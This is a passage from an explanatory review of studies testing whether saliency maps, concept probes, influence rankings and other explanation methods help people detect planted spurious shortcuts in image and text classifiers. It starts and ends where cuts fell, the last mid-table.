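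The participants also varied in how closely they resembled the engineer Adebayo and colleagues imagined. Thirty were machine learning researchers and 21 were practitioners. Another 50 reported major familiarity with the subject, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none. The published medians pool all these groups, and pool visible with non-visible signals, so a skilled subgroup could have done much better than the table suggests.

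### Whether a warning makes people more accurate or only more suspicious

Warning participants lowered the median rating for the normal model from 4 to 3 among TCAV users and in the control group, which had no explanations that could have revealed a fault. The median did not change for users of SmoothGrad or influence functions, and it did not rise in any group. This suggests that warnings made some people more suspicious of normal models, though Adebayo and colleagues do not report a test comparing warned and blinded participants.

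Psychologists separate suspicion from accuracy with a measure called $d'$. If $H$ is the share of spurious models that people reject, $F$ is the share of normal models that they reject, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Suppose that blinded testers reject 30 percent of spurious models and 10 percent of normal ones, which gives a $d'$ of 0.76. After a warning, they reject 60 percent of spurious models and 31 percent of normal ones, which gives 0.75. They now catch twice as many spurious models because they are more willing to reject models of either kind, but they are no better at telling the two kinds apart.

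The TCAV ratings fit this pattern, because the warning lowered both medians by one point. They could also reflect a real improvement that the medians are too coarse to show. A better test would ask participants to accept or reject several models of each kind, so that researchers could calculate $H$ and $F$. It would also ask them to name the signal, to distinguish testers who point to the hospital tag from those who reject a model only because they were warned it might have a flaw.

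### Learning to predict a biased classifier

The most favourable evidence for saliency maps comes from a different task, predicting a classifier's answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could learn to do this, using 1,150 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new pictures.

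Some participants saw only pictures and answers during the study phase, while others also saw maps from one of six methods. A third group saw maps of what stands out in the picture, made without the classifier. This group controlled for the possibility that any heat map makes people pay closer attention. Nobody saw maps during the guessing phase, so a map could not give away the answer.

The first task used a new version of the wolf and husky classifier, which relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. The researchers chose pictures so that the classifier was right half the time, so someone who always named the correct animal would match its answers on only half the pictures. Participants without maps matched its answers on 56 percent of the pictures in the first session, 66 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. Those who had studied Grad-CAM maps scored 78, 86 and 84 percent.

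Colin and colleagues measured each method's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of participants who used it by the accuracy of participants without maps, and combining the results from the three sessions. A value of 1 means the map made no difference. In the second task, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. In the third, an ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

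| Map during study | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for the wolves and huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

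The wolf result is better evidence than the original study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which had no comparison group. Colin and colleagues put different people in each group and measured what they could predict, not whether they trusted the classifier. The result also suggests that maps can help people find a visible signal they didn't already know about, since participants who had studied the maps did much better than those who had seen only the same kind of pictures and answers. But participants only had to learn that snow goes with "wolf", not decide whether this was a fault.

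Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed in the fox task for much the same reason that a heat map can't identify a blur. Highlighting a fox's ears doesn't reveal whether the classifier responds to their width, colour or pointed shape. They tested this idea with an automatic measure of how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look to people. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and similarity was high for every method in the fox task.

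The explanation is plausible, but the correlation supports it less strongly than it first appears to. It covers six methods but only three tasks, and the usefulness of maps varied greatly between tasks. Anything else that set the foxes apart, such as a more complicated classifier or less consistent errors, could have produced a similar correlation. A direct test would use the same classifier and pictures and tell some participants what feature to look for in the highlighted region.

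Colin and colleagues also found that an automatic score from a deletion test poorly predicted how useful the maps were to people. Some of the methods it ranked highest were among the least useful.

### Judging whether a single answer is right

A person who uses a classifier often needs to know whether to accept one particular answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied this with 320 lay participants and no planted defect. Participants saw a picture, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Different groups also saw one of four aids:

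- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a limited set of pixels that makes the class score as high as possible
- a map from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture and does not use the classifier
- the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class

The test pictures included both natural photographs and adversarial ones. These are the average percentages of correct decisions:

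| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar pictures than with Grad-CAM or the object finder. For dog breeds, no aid improved on the confidence score, and both Extremal Perturbation and the similar pictures made people significantly worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people know everyday objects much better than dog breeds. A map that highlights a dog's face is of little use to someone who doesn't know what that breed's face should look like.

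The maps looked more useful when the researchers left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted any label with at least 55 percent confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People shown the confidence score reached 84.8 percent, and those who also saw a map reached up to 88.8 percent. But people shown the object finder's output also beat the simple rule by at least about 6 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the main object, which requires no information about how the classifier works.

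These decisions differ from a search for a spurious signal. If a classifier labels a wolf correctly because of the snow, the right decision is to accept the label, even though the classifier has a serious fault. A tester who used the map to detect the fault and rejected the label would be marked wrong in this experiment. The poor results for dog breeds are therefore evidence against using maps to check individual answers, but only indirect evidence about using them for debugging.

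### Asking directly which feature mattered

In an experiment reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, researchers asked people what a model used. The researchers wrote captions on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. Every caption correctly named the object in one version of the data and was a random word in another. They trained a network on each version, then tested whether it could recognise the objects in pictures without captions.

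Fifty people on Mechanical Turk looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, four pictures at a time. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, and how sure they were. Their ratings correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

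The maps of the taxi pictures misled people. The test without captions indicated that both networks relied mostly on the picture. For the network with correct captions, participants thought the caption mattered more. For the network with random captions, they saw no clear difference, although a random word could not have helped it recognise a taxi.

The answer is more certain for the network with random captions. For the other network, the test without captions shows only that the picture was sufficient, not that the network ignored the caption. Given Clark and colleagues' findings, it is also possible that the captions received high attribution because they stood out, and that participants read the maps correctly.

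Sixt and colleagues asked a similar question and checked the model more carefully, but they tested other kinds of explanation instead of saliency maps. Their pictures show two invented animals made of blocks, which differ in leg position. They planted two more signals by making one animal more often blue and the other more often red, and by giving them differently shaped blocks. They then changed one property at a time. Changing the colour reversed 7.1 percent of the model's answers, and changing the legs reversed 41.7 percent.

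After watching three training videos, participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the model. One group used only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the model's output. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered to change the model's answer. A third group saw sets of pictures with highlighted regions, each set representing a concept that an algorithm had extracted from the model.

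The researchers kept the answers of 192 participants. Those shown the grid were right 80.8 percent of the time and those shown counterfactuals 84.5 percent, not a significant difference. Those shown concepts were right only 32.2 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and four out of five of them wrongly thought that the background mattered.

Colour and shape occupy the same part of the picture, so a highlighted animal could mean that the model used either. In their written reasons, some participants said they expected a relevant feature to be completely highlighted in every picture. Others decided that colour couldn't matter because they had seen both blue and red examples of each animal. Most people who reasoned in this all-or-nothing way failed to find the colour signal, while some who thought in terms of probabilities could handle the exceptions. People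 would also need to think in terms of probabilities to notice that a model relies on a hospital tag that appears on only some X-rays.

The grid is a demanding baseline for any explanation because it uses only pictures and predictions. Sixt and colleagues note that Twitter users discovered, apparently by looking at the results, that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people. But only 59 percent of participants with the grid found the colour signal, compared with 82 percent of those with counterfactuals.

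### Newer studies with people

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study in which participants look for defects in two models designed to be interpretable. One model presents each concept as a set of image patches, and the other uses concepts described in words. The researchers added some potentially spurious concepts to the second model's list. Participants mark the concepts that the model should not use, which measures detection more directly than a trust rating does.

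The instructions explain spurious correlations with the example of wolves and snow, and tell participants that the models are affected by them. Participants are therefore closer to the warned group of 2022 than to an engineer who suspects nothing. They also judge concepts that have already been separated, one at a time, whereas someone looking at a saliency map has to work out what the highlighted pixels have in common before judging whether the model should use it.

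Two studies from 2026 involve saliency maps but address other questions. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 participants from 21 countries to identify which target a map was explaining in pictures with at least two objects. This tests whether a map is specific to one object, which a useful map should be, but a map could pass and still fail to reveal a shortcut.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from three differently trained models. They said whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the model's classification. These ratings show which maps people like, but in a test with planted defects, high trust in a spurious model would be a bad result, because the map should have made people doubt the model.

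### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because people were asked different questions. To predict the wolf classifier's next answer, a person only needs to notice that it depends on snow. To reject the spurious dog classifier, a person must notice that the background is highlighted, conclude that the model relies on it, and decide that this makes the model unfit to sell. If 80 percent of people take the first step, 70 percent of those take the second, and 60 percent of those take the third, only about 34 percent of people reject the model, even though most noticed the highlighted background.

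The predictions differed too. The wolf classifier was wrong half the time, and its errors, such as calling a husky in the snow a wolf, fitted the same rule as its maps. In the 2020 study, the backgrounds in the spurious model's pictures matched the breeds, so its predictions were correct, which gave people a reason to disregard an odd map. A tester with access to more pictures could look for ones in which the suspected signal and the real subject point to different labels, but neither of Adebayo and colleagues' studies asked participants to do this.

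The choice of maps may also have limited how well people did. Grad-CAM, which highlights whole regions, was the most useful method for the wolves, but Adebayo and colleagues gave participants only maps that score individual pixels. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Noise can't be the full explanation, though, since SmoothGrad helped people predict the wolf classifier but did not lead participants in the 2022 study to reject the spurious model.

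Experience with machine learning seems to matter less than one might expect. Lay participants learned to predict the wolf classifier's output in a few minutes, while the 2020 participants, most of whom had such experience, disagreed about the spurious model. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 AI experts, who found similar training pictures significantly more useful than Grad-CAM, much as lay participants had.

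Knowledge of the subject is probably more important, but these experiments varied it only by changing the task. None of them tested radiologists on maps of an X-ray classifier that relied on a planted tag. A radiologist could recognise that a highlighted area has no medical meaning and notice wrong diagnoses that an engineer would miss. An engineer who can't grade a knee X-ray has neither advantage, and so might rely on the map more than the people who judged dogs did.

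## How other kinds of explanation fare on the same defects

Even an accurate saliency map can't show which property of the highlighted pixels matters, and it covers only the image being tested. Concept methods address the first limit by measuring how a model responds to a property a person can name. Rankings of training images address the second by pointing to the data the model learned from. Adebayo and colleagues tested both approaches on the same kinds of planted signal used to test the maps.

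### Testing for a named concept

To find out whether a bone-age model uses hospital tags, a TCAV user collects some X-rays with tags and some without. She passes both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier, called a probe, learns to separate the two sets of activations, and its weights form a concept vector $v$ that points from "no tag" towards "tag". If $h$ stands for the activations at that layer, the sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept on image $x$ is

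$$\nabla_h S_c(x) \cdot v$$

A positive value means moving the activations slightly towards "tag" would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive value. If 90 of 100 pre-puberty hands have a positive value, the score is 0.9. Since only the sign counts, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image still scores 1.

TCAV could in principle identify a blur, because the user can supply blurred images as the concept. After a first trial on their bird and dog images in 2020, Adebayo and colleagues thought TCAV might detect the planted backgrounds, but cautioned that this needed much more testing.

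In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag, the stripes and the blur alongside six clinical concepts for the bone-age task: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. They used 325 images per concept, and a radiologist marked the clinical regions. They trained each probe 100 times to guard against chance results, then compared sets of concept scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

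TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. When they looked only at the clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any of the three signals. So an engineer who tested the joints and the wrist but didn't think to test for the tag would get no warning of it.

This second result is plausible, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. If the test compares one score per clinical concept, it has only six scores for each model. It can then reach significance at the 5 percent level only if, below some cut-off, one model has at least five more scores than the other. A real change could also leave the TCAV score the same. If a model came to rely on the tag and gave the wrist a tenth of its former weight, the sign of its sensitivity to the wrist would not change, and neither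 would the score.

Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than saliency maps, because it indicated that the normal models did not rely on the signals. But the published results are hard to interpret. For saliency maps, a false alarm occurs when a normal model's explanation resembles a spurious model's. The TCAV table shows no significant difference on this measure, which would suggest a false alarm if the comparison were the same. The researchers treat this as a good result, so they presumably compared something else.

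### Letting an algorithm choose the concepts

ACE, a method from Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), removes the need to think of the concept first. It divides images into segments, groups similar segments and uses each group as a concept for TCAV. If one group consisted of hospital tags, a high score for it could alert an engineer who had never suspected the tags.

Adebayo and colleagues checked how often ACE's segmentation step isolated the planted signal. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. They concluded that ACE might not work for hidden signals.

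For the tag, this conclusion may be too pessimistic. ACE pools segments from many images, so it doesn't need to isolate the tag in every one. With 40 tagged X-rays, a rate of 25 percent would give about ten segments that each contain a tag, which might be enough to form a group. The experiment measured only the segmentation, so it doesn't show whether the later steps would have found the group or scored it highly. The blur is a more basic problem because it covers the whole background and has no outline.

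### Concept vectors that learn a shortcut

A probe is a small classifier, so it can learn a shortcut too. Suppose all the tagged X-rays in the example set come from one hospital, whose machine produces higher-contrast images. The probe could separate the two sets by contrast, and its "tag" vector would then point towards contrast. If the bone-age model responded to contrast, TCAV would wrongly indicate that it responded to tags.

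Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do without learning its concept. They worked with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, buildings and cars. For each, they followed the same steps:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Collect images that don't contain the object but that the probe wrongly classifies as containing it.
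3. Train a second probe that treats these false positives as examples of the object.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without.

The standard probes were right 81 percent of the time on average. The second probes had never trained on an image of the object, but they were right 74 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The two vectors for each object were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", different objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

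Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, and that high accuracy does not show that a vector represents its concept. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is less certain because the procedure makes the two probes alike in ways unrelated to shortcuts. The second probe's positive examples were selected using the first probe, and both probes used the same negative examples. Some false positives may also share real features with the object. For example, a horse probe that responds to a donkey's legs and mane has learned something about horses.

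They also found that probes designed to ignore an object's position, or to match its location in the image, generally represented the concept better. A simpler remedy for a tag is to paste it onto a randomly chosen half of a set of X-rays, so that the two halves differ systematically only in the tag.

### Ranking the training images

If a model learned a shortcut from its training data, the images that taught it the shortcut may reveal it. In symbols, the influence of a training image $x_i$ on the loss for a test image $x_t$ is

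$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta L(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i)$$

As before, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. A large negative value means the training image helped the model with this test image. Ranking the training images by influence gives a short list that a person can inspect.

A simplified case shows what the list could reveal. Suppose that the last layer of a bone-age network receives two features, one for the shape of the hand and one for the tag. If we ignore $H$ and the training images have the same label and the same error, the strength of each one's influence is proportional to the dot product of its features with those of the test image:

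| Training image, with its features | Test hand with a tag (1, 3) | Test hand without a tag (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar hand, no tag (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Different hand, with a tag (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |

Tagged training images rank first for the tagged test hand, even if the hands in them look different, but last for the untagged one. The engineer therefore still has to choose a test image that contains the signal.

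In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training images by influence for each of 50 test images with planted backgrounds. They report that 91 percent of the most influential 1 percent, or 86 images per test image, were "spurious". They don't explain the word or give a baseline. In their main experiment every training image had a planted background, so they probably mean that the influential images had the same background as the test image.

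If so, a random choice would score about 50 percent, and 91 percent is well above that. But every image with the same background also showed the same kind of animal, so a sound model that looked only at the animals might get a similar score by ranking birds highest for a bird and dogs highest for a dog. A comparison with a normal model, or with some birds on bamboo in the training set, would have shown whether the score came from the backgrounds or the animals.

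### When a better score is a bad sign

The 2022 experiments compared spurious and normal models. Because influence functions can be inaccurate for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues first trained a simpler "student" model to imitate each network from a compressed version of the activations in all its layers. The students' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the original networks, which leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, so a ranking of training images by influence may partly reflect the student rather than the network. On 150 test images, the rankings agreed well with those from two other methods, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76.

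When the test image contained the planted signal, the share of top-ranked training images with the same signal was higher for spurious models than for normal ones. This held for all three signals, including the blur, which neither saliency maps nor TCAV had detected reliably. But the researchers knew which training images they had blurred. An engineer without that knowledge would have to notice that the backgrounds of the top-ranked images were all slightly out of focus.

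The identical class metric, a common way to judge such rankings, would have misled her. The metric, which Hanawa and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. In both the bone-age and the knee tasks, it was higher for the spurious models than for the normal ones, even though a high value seems to show that the model has grouped the images sensibly.

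The planted signal explains why. Suppose the ten most influential images for a pre-puberty hand normally include seven other pre-puberty hands and three from the next stage, which look similar. If a model relies on the tag, tagged images fill the list. Only pre-puberty images carried the tag in training, so all ten match the test image's class, and the metric rises from 0.7 to 1. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give "illusory confidence" in a spurious model.

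The increase probably depends on testing images from the class in which the signal was planted. If the tester pasted the tag onto a late-puberty hand, the top-ranked images might still be tagged pre-puberty hands, and the metric would fall. But a tester would do this only if she already suspected the tag.

### Saliency maps of the training images

Even a good list of influential images leaves the engineer to work out what they have in common. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines the list with saliency maps, by showing which parts of an influential training image matter for a particular test image. It first scores each training image by the angle between two gradients:

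$$S(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

Here $z$ stands for an image with its label. A value near 1 means that a small training step that reduces the loss on one image would also reduce the loss on the other, while a value near −1 means that the step would increase the other image's loss. The second stage computes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image and displays it as a heat map.

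The researchers chose the cosine because influence functions often returned outliers and other images with high loss. For example, if a test image has the gradient (1, 0), a typical training image has (1, 0.1) and a mislabelled one has (5, 20), the dot products with the test image are 1 and 5, so ranking by dot product puts the mislabelled image first. The cosines are 0.995 and 0.24, so ranking by cosine puts the typical image first. The tendency to return high-loss images makes influence functions useful for finding label errors but less useful for explaining ordinary predictions.

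Their main demonstration uses the sheep classifier whose Grad-CAM map highlighted the animal instead of the missing red square. The square was in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, and the network often mistook sheep without it for cows. The new method selected a training image of a sheep with the square, and the map of that image highlighted the square.

An engineer who has only test images without the signal would face this situation, so the result is encouraging, but it rests on a single example. The choice of training image also adds little evidence, because the researchers had put the square on the sheep images in the training set, so a randomly chosen sheep would probably have had one. The useful evidence is the highlighted square, but the demonstration doesn't include a normal model to show whether such a bright patch would be highlighted anyway.

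A larger experiment used dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. The researchers added a coloured patch to between 0 and 100 percent of the training images of dogs, in 17 steps, and trained a network at each step. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, the networks increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs. For five such ships per network, the researchers mapped the ten training images that most harmed the prediction. The share of the brightest pixels in these maps that fell inside the patch also rose as more dogs had the patch.

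The rise may have occurred because the maps reflected the networks' growing reliance on the patch, or only because more of the selected dog images contained a patch for the maps to highlight. The test images also contained the patch, so this experiment concerns a known signal and does not confirm the sheep result.

The researchers also tested the maps without a planted signal. They took 1,000 pairs of a test image and a helpful image that the network had not trained on. For each pair, they kept only the 10 percent of the helpful image's pixels that its map ranked highest, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured the change in loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10 percent. The maps therefore identify pixels that matter for learning, but an engineer would still have to recognise what those pixels show.

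### Removing one token at a time

All these methods explain a prediction or a concept that someone has chosen. Another approach is to score a large collection of images automatically and show people only the suspicious ones. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) do this for vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process each as a separate unit called a token.

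The transformers in the study divide an image into 196 tokens. The method removes each token in turn, runs the model on the rest and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. A transformer can process the remaining tokens without any filling, but a convolutional network needs a full picture, so a tester has to cover the patch with grey or some other filling, which might affect the answer.

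Kang and colleagues then use two scores to compare the influence of tokens inside and outside a hand-drawn box around the object. The average score (A-TSI) divides the mean influence outside the box by the mean influence inside it, and the maximum score (M-TSI) divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 means the surroundings have more influence than the object.

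Suppose the box covers 46 tokens, and removing one of them lowers the probability by 0.01 on average and by 0.10 at most. A watermark covers one of the 150 tokens outside the box. Removing that token lowers the probability by 0.25, and removing any other token outside the box has no effect. The maximum score is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, which is a clear warning. The average score is only about 0.17, because it also counts the 149 tokens that have no effect.

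Kang and colleagues scored three transformers of the same design on ImageNet's validation images, leaving out those in which the box covered almost everything. One had learned from labels in the usual way. The other two, DINO and MAE, had first trained on images without labels. These are the average scores:

| Score and images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, all three models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
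| Maximum, at least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average, all three models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average, at least one model wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

They conclude that models generally rely less on the surroundings in images they classify correctly. The table supports this for the maximum score, but the average score shows the opposite for the supervised and MAE models. For objects that cover more than 80 tokens, even the maximum score is higher on correctly classified images for these two models. The conclusion holds mainly for DINO and for small objects.

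Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred images with high scores and found some in which the most influential tokens covered a watermark. Nobody had planted these watermarks or set up the method to look for them. The method is one of the few here that have pointed to signals in real data that nobody already suspected.

Many other high scores had more benign causes. Among correctly classified images, the space bar was one of the three highest-scoring classes for every model. The box surrounds only the space bar, but a model can reasonably use the rest of the keyboard. Ping-pong balls and pucks also scored high, because they are tiny and the model relied on the players and the setting. Whether relying on such context counts as a shortcut depends on what the developer wants the model to do, so a high score is a reason to inspect an image but does not by itself show that the model has a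 defect.

Kang and colleagues also applied the method to breast scans and showed examples in which the models gave importance to tissue outside the breast. They planted no signal in these experiments, so we don't know how many shortcuts the method missed. The method would probably have trouble with a blurred background. If the blur covers 150 tokens, removing one leaves 149 that carry the same information, and the probability may hardly change. The method would also overlook a watermark printed across the object, because the watermark is inside the box.

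### Grouping heat maps and correcting the model

SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis) computes heat maps for many images and groups similar maps, so that a person can inspect a few examples from each group. It needs no boxes. It exposed the aeroplane classifier's reliance on image borders. It can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut changes the maps enough for them to form their own group.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy as part of a larger comparison of ways to correct a model. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by using small datasets in which a confounder, such as a watermark, almost always appeared with the same class in both the training and validation images.

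Most correction methods need to know which images break this pattern. If nearly all the dogs have a watermark and nearly all the cats lack one, the informative images are the dogs without it and the cats with it. The researchers ran each method that needs these group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They compared five methods:

- **Group DRO** trains the model to reduce its loss on whichever group it handles worst.
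- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- **P-ClArC** finds a concept vector for the confounder and removes that direction from the network's activations.
- **RR-ClArC** uses a similar vector but penalises the model during training for being sensitive to it.
- **CFKD** generates altered versions of images that change the model's answer, and adds such images to the training data to break the link between the confounder and the class. It doesn't need group labels.

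The last three, which use explanations, generally did better than the first two. CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by an independent group would be valuable.

The results for detection were less encouraging. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size, and creating the labels by hand is often impractical. In a dataset of 1,000 images where 1 percent break the pattern, SpRAy would have to identify about five dogs without a watermark, among 500, as a separate group. This is a serious limitation for three of the four methods that need labels to work, as well as for Group DRO, because a mistake about a handful of images could mislabel an entire group.

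The two ClArC methods also depend on a good concept vector. The work on probes suggests that a vector trained to represent the watermark could also partly represent dogs, in which case removing it might make the model worse at recognising dogs.

The same shortage of images makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If 1 percent of 200 validation images break the pattern, the developer can check the corrected model on only two images, and its accuracy on them can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Overall accuracy could favour the wrong model. A model that relies entirely on the watermark would be right on 99 percent of the validation images, while a model that ignored it and recognised 95 percent of the animals would score lower.

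## What the failures imply for explanation methods in general

After their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues suggested that detecting spurious signals might require a "completely different paradigm of methods". To get from a few kinds of map and a few planted faults to explanation methods in general takes an argument with three premises:

1. A debugging tool should expose defects that its user does not already suspect.
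2. Planted defects are a fair sample of such defects, and fairly easy ones to find.
3. The tested methods fail on them.

If these are all true, nobody should assume that the methods will work on real defects without evidence that they do. A map may still sometimes reveal a real defect, as happened with the source tag on the horse photographs. The call for a new paradigm is a stronger claim, which would require evidence that better versions of the existing methods would fail too.

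### Whether a debugging tool has to find unsuspected defects

The first premise may be too strict. Doctors often order tests to confirm a suspicion, and a developer could use saliency maps the same way. Adebayo and colleagues accept this use for visible signals.

But this defence leaves little use for the maps. A developer who suspects a hospital tag can test for it more directly by pasting it onto some X-rays. Saliency maps are also valued partly because of cases like the horse photographs, where nobody had suspected the tag.

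A tool that finds only a few unsuspected defects could still be worth using, because the developer can check each one directly. But she may wrongly take normal-looking maps as reassurance. Suppose that 10 percent of models rely on a hidden shortcut, and that inspecting the maps exposes one in five of those models and never raises a false alarm. If an inspection finds nothing, the chance that the model relies on a shortcut falls only from 10 percent to about 8 percent (8 in 98). The ability to find unsuspected defects therefore matters most for people who approve a model because its maps look normal, and less for people who use maps to get ideas about what to test.

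### Whether a pasted tag resembles a real shortcut

Pasted tags and blurred backgrounds may differ from the shortcuts that networks learn from ordinary data, and a pasted tag should in several ways be easier to find. It has a definite place in the picture, it appears on every training image of one class, and the experimenters kept only models whose predictions depended on it heavily. A natural shortcut may be weaker or have no location. In a 2019 case that Adebayo and colleagues cite, a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, which may not leave a mark in any one part of an X-ray.

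Planted defects can also be harder to find than natural ones. Natural shortcuts usually have exceptions, which cause mistakes that reveal the shortcut, while the backgrounds in the 2020 user study always matched the breeds. The blur is harder to see than many natural shortcuts.

The tag therefore supports the argument better than the blur does. If people overlook a bold tag in the maps, they will probably also overlook something fainter or more spread out. But the experimenters chose their defects rather than sampling real ones at random, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of real defects the maps would expose. The results still give reason for doubt, which is enough to support the modest conclusion about the burden of proof.

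### Whether the tests covered enough methods, networks and people

The methods did not reliably succeed, but they did not fail completely. Blinded participants did not clearly reject the spurious model in 2022, but a trained detector could tell spurious from normal models by their maps, and Grad-CAM maps helped lay people learn the wolf classifier's rule.

Even this conclusion has a narrow basis. The 2022 study used four attribution methods, two network designs and 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The results might have been better with a different method, a larger network or participants who knew the subject well. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that other explanation methods exist and that their findings may not apply to other kinds of data.

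These gaps don't refute the argument, because its conclusion is only that success needs evidence. But they leave open whether the failures have a general cause or are specific to the methods and networks tested. Research on text, a mathematical theorem and experiments with differently trained networks all help answer that question.

### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text and checked whether attribution methods ranked the right words first. They used film reviews from two collections, SST2 and IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each they added artificial examples, which made the datasets 20 percent larger. The examples contained new symbols, which we can write as #0 and #1, and one of three rules set the label:

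- **Single token.** The label is 0 if the text contains #0 and 1 if it contains #1.
- **Token in context.** The same symbols determine the label, but only if a further special symbol is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both symbols are present, and their order determines the label.

The researchers inserted the symbols at random and then set the label to match, so the original words of an artificial example could not predict its label. Networks trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7 percent of new artificial examples correctly, compared with 50 percent for networks trained on the original data. This is strong evidence that the first group used the planted rule, for much the same reason as in the bird experiments with random labels.

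The main score was precision, the share of the shortcut's symbols that a method placed at the top of its ranking. If the shortcut has $k$ symbols and $D$ is the set of test examples, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}$$

A method that always finds one symbol of a two-symbol shortcut and misses the other scores 0.5. The table gives the results for SST2, whose texts are about 20 words long. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word, and BERT is a transformer that processes all the words together.

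| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

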